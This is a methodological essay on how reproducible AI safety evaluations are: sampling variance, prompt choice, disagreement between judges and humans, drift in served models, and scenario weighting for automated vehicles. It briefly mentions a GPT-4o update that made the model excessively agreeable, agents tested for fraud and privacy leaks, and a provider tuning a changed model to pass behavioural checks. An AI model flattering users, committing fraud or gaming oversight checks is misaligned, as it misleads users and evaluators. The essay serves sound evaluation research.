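In late 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, on the same public question sets (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The tests measured ability rather than safety, but the share of wrong answers can be treated as a failure rate.

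On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's institute first measured an error rate of 10.1%, the UK's 5.2% and the US's 3.6%. The institutes compared their code and transcripts and traced the differences to how they extracted the final answer and the maximum length they set for the model's replies. After debugging, Singapore's error rate fell to 3.8%, within 0.2 percentage points of the US figure. Those two institutes had used the same worked examples in their prompts.

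The institutes found the fault because their results disagreed. If all three had used the same faulty code, they might have agreed on about 10% and had no reason to look further. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network, now called NAAIMES, advises testers to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to catch a broken set-up, but testers who look for errors only when their results differ from the developer's will tend to reproduce the developer's figure, including any mistakes in it.

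On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately used different instructions. The UK scored 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US, which put the most work into its prompt, 82.7. The UK and US gave margins of 0.4 and 0.3, about one standard error for a test of about 12,000 questions. The standard deviation between the three scores is 4.7, so sampling error accounts for less than 1% of the variance. Institutes following an agreed protocol would probably differ by less, but a test standard that doesn't specify the prompt's wording could lead to gaps of this size.

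### A hundred replies to the same prompt

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The *temperature* setting controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one. NAAIMES warns that replies can vary even at zero, for example because of how the provider groups requests for processing.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) measured how often GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B gave unsafe replies to 90 prompts. The prompts came from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories. One phase imitated ordinary benchmarking, with three replies per prompt at temperature zero. The other collected 100 replies per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged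 the replies.

A safe reply scored 1, a reply that did not clearly refuse a harmful request scored 0.5, and a harmful or incoherent reply scored 0. The paper gives detailed figures for two of the models.

| At temperature zero | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, 3 replies per prompt | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| Failure rate, 100 replies per prompt | 19.5% | 7.8% |
| Harmful replies only | 5.4% | 1.3% |
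| Harmful replies and unclear refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% |

Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides large differences in risk. Gemma and GPT-OSS look alike in the first row and very different in the second, but an unclear refusal counts as half a failure in the first row and a whole failure in the second. Scoring the 100-reply results the same way as the three-reply results gives 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS.

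These scores are still well below 0.978 and 0.989, and the number of replies can't explain the gaps. An average of three replies is noisier than an average of 100, but it has the same expected value. With 270 independent replies per model, the scores should fall within about 0.03 of that value 95% of the time, but the gaps are 0.10 and 0.065. Something else must have differed between the phases, perhaps the judge's instructions or the way the models were served.

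The order of the two models didn't change either. Gemma's shortfall from a perfect score was already twice that of GPT-OSS in the three-reply phase (0.022 against 0.011). The comparison depends more on what counts as a failure. Gemma fails 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS if incoherent replies count, 4 times if only harmful replies count, and 11 times if harmful replies and unclear refusals count.

Repeated sampling is better suited to finding prompts that fail occasionally. If a prompt produces an unsafe reply 5% of the time, three replies will all be safe in 86% of cases, but 100 replies will all be safe in only 0.6%. As expected, the share of prompts with no observed failure was lower in the 100-reply phase for all four models. Broadwater also cites research by Erik Larsen in which models often switched between refusing and complying with the same harmful request when the random seed or temperature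 changed.

### When an estimate has "settled"

According to Broadwater, estimates stabilise after about 20 to 50 replies per prompt, and testers could stop sampling then. The paper gives no tolerance or error probability for this advice. Any average appears to settle, because its standard error falls quickly at first and then slowly. For a prompt with a failure rate of 20%, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points after 20 replies, 5.7 after 50 and 4.0 after 100. After 50 replies, the estimate could still easily be off by ten points.

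The average over all 90 prompts is much more precise. Even with 20 replies per prompt, its standard error is below one percentage point for Gemma, so a stable average is accurate for those 90 prompts and that judge, but it may be far from the failure rate for other prompts. The formula from the robot shelf benchmark also applies, with prompts in place of arrangements and replies in place of attempts. Broadwater doesn't separate the variance between prompts from the variance between replies to the same prompt, but suppose the two are equal for Gemma.

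| Prompts | Replies per prompt | Standard error for new prompts of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3 | 3.4 points |
| 90 | 20 | 3.0 points |
| 90 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 9,000 | 1 | 0.4 points |

The last two rows use the same number of replies. A tester who wants to estimate the average risk should therefore use the available replies to test new prompts drawn from the nominal distribution. Drawing five prompts from each of 18 categories is a reasonable way to cover a benchmark, but users don't send requests in those proportions.

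Broadwater's calibration tests suggest that the measured risk depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Gemma failed about 5.5% of the time on a separate set of safety prompts, compared with 19.5% in the main study, with both run at temperature zero. If the judge counted failures in the same way, changing the prompts changed the measured risk by a factor of about 3.5.

Even an estimate that has settled will vary somewhat from run to run. Under the same assumption about the variance, estimates from two runs with 9,000 replies to the same 90 prompts would usually differ by less than 0.8 percentage points, if the replies are independent and the model does not change between runs.

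### Agents and faulty tasks

In 2025, the network tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 79 computer security puzzles from the Intercode benchmark, with ten attempts at each puzzle. One model solved 39 of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same with 45. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent can solve a given puzzle.

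The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. That would happen if most of the remaining uncertainty came from the choice of puzzles, which was the same for every attempt.

Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on the puzzles by 39% but changed Model F's score little. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models.) Testers who use different temperatures could therefore disagree about Model E even if they agree about Model F.

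Flaws in the test caused some failures. One puzzle's instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. More generally, a keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The agents might have failed those attempts anyway, but laboratories that use the same faulty puzzles will all tend to underestimate what the agents can do.

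### Graders that disagree

A person or a model has to decide whether each reply is a failure. In the other half of the 2025 exercise, the network gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether they would commit fraud or leak private information. People and two language models graded the results. One model disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%.

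Many disagreements between people and the model judges were about borderline behaviour. If an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask for clarification, people counted it as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while the judges sometimes passed it because the harm wasn't complete. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but both judges were stricter than people in Mandarin Chinese, so testers can't correct every result by the same amount.

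*IndicSafe* (2026), a study of South Asian languages, compared GPT-4o's safety labels with those of 18 bilingual annotators on 3,000 replies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.64. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", raised it only to 0.67.

The effect on a measured failure rate is easy to calculate. If the true rate is r, and a judge flags a share s of real failures and a share f of safe replies, the measured rate averages

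r·s + (1 − r)·f.

Suppose 5% of replies are harmful. A judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones gives an estimated harm rate of 6.4%. A judge that catches 70% and wrongly flags 8% gives 11.1% for the same replies. False alarms distort the estimate most when harmful replies are rare. If only 0.1% of replies are harmful, the first judge still gives about 2.1%, and all laboratories that use this judge will get about the same figure.

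Testers can correct for the judge's error by having people grade a random sample of the replies and subtracting the average difference between the judge's grades and theirs from the judge's overall result. If the judge and people disagree on a quarter of replies, the correction has a standard error of up to 4 percentage points with 156 human labels and about 0.9 with 3,000. Collecting more replies from the model without having people grade them doesn't reduce this standard error.

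Human labels vary too. Seah and colleagues found that annotators sometimes judged the same agent run differently. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that annotators in an earlier exercise on chatbots occasionally changed their own verdict when they saw a prompt again.

### Changes to the model between tests

Repeating a test requires access to the same system. A model name such as "gpt-4o" refers to an online service, and the provider can change the model, its system prompt, its safety filters or its servers without changing the name. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. A safety test run during those days and another run a week later would have measured different systems under the same name.

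Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested whether the "fingerprint" label that OpenAI attached to replies could identify the system that produced them. OpenAI says this label identifies the configuration that served the request. Over two months, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt 69,600 times, divided equally among six model names, with temperature zero and a fixed seed.

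Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints. Even the four dated versions, which users generally expect to stay fixed, returned between 37 and 163. No fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the replies under any name, so two random requests to the same name would share a fingerprint less than a fifth of the time.

A new fingerprint doesn't prove that the model behaves differently, because it may only mean that another group of servers handled the request. But without a stable label, a tester who gets a different failure rate can't tell whether the original result was wrong, the method differed or the system changed. NAAIMES tells testers to record the model version, provider and settings. These records are necessary, but a version name alone may not identify what was tested. Different providers can serve the same open model with different capabilities, for instance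 by storing its parameters at lower precision.

One precaution is to run a fixed set of prompts before and after the main test. With 1,060 replies each time, a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 15% would be easy to detect, but a rise to 11% would not. Ristea and Mavroudis discuss similar behavioural checks and point out that a provider who knew the prompts could tune a changed model to pass the checks.

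They also describe a stronger method, in which secure hardware signs each reply with a code tied to the exact model and configuration, so the tester would see any change to either. However, the provider has to cooperate, and commercial services don't yet have the necessary hardware and engineering in place.

### Scenario catalogues for automated vehicles

Choosing scenarios for testing automated vehicles raises the same difficulty as choosing prompts. Engineers often judge progress by how much of their scenario catalogue they have covered. Zhao and colleagues argue that coverage is not a sound basis for deciding when to stop testing, partly because it depends on how engineers divide continuous quantities such as speed and distance into intervals. If a catalogue uses six such quantities, halving every interval produces 64 times as many scenarios, so running one test from each original scenario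 would cover less than 2% of the new catalogue.

The share of failed tests can also be far from the risk on the road. Suppose a laboratory divides its tests equally among ten kinds of scenario, and the vehicle fails 2% of the tests of one kind and none of the others. The laboratory finds a failure rate of 0.2%. If that kind makes up 1% of the scenarios the vehicle encounters on the road, the true risk is 0.02%. Another laboratory that divides its tests equally among 50 kinds, including the one that causes failures, would find 0.04%. Each laboratory could get nearly the same result every time it repeated its tests, even though both results overstate the true risk.

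To get the risk on the road, testers have to weight each kind of scenario by how often it occurs:

r* = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ,

where wᵢ is the share of scenarios of kind i on the road and rᵢ is the risk within that kind. They also have to draw the tests within each kind as they arise in traffic, or reweight them as in importance sampling.

Simulation makes it easy to run many scenarios, but simulators are biased. Zhao and colleagues split the gap between a simulated estimate and a road estimate into two sampling errors and the difference between the true risks in simulation and on the road. Running more tests reduces only the sampling errors. To account for the difference in true risk, they propose comparing the two estimates and then widening the simulated interval by the largest difference consistent with the comparison.

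Simulation may add little to road tests. In one example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%. After improving the simulator, the testers run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get 2.8%, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 3.0%. Allowing for a difference of up to two percentage points between simulator and road widens the interval to 0.7% to 5.0%, at 90% confidence. The 500 road scenarios alone give 1.8% to 5.0% at 95% confidence, so the simulated runs haven't improved the estimate. Even with unlimited simulated runs, the interval would be four percentage points wide, compared with 3.2 for the road tests alone.
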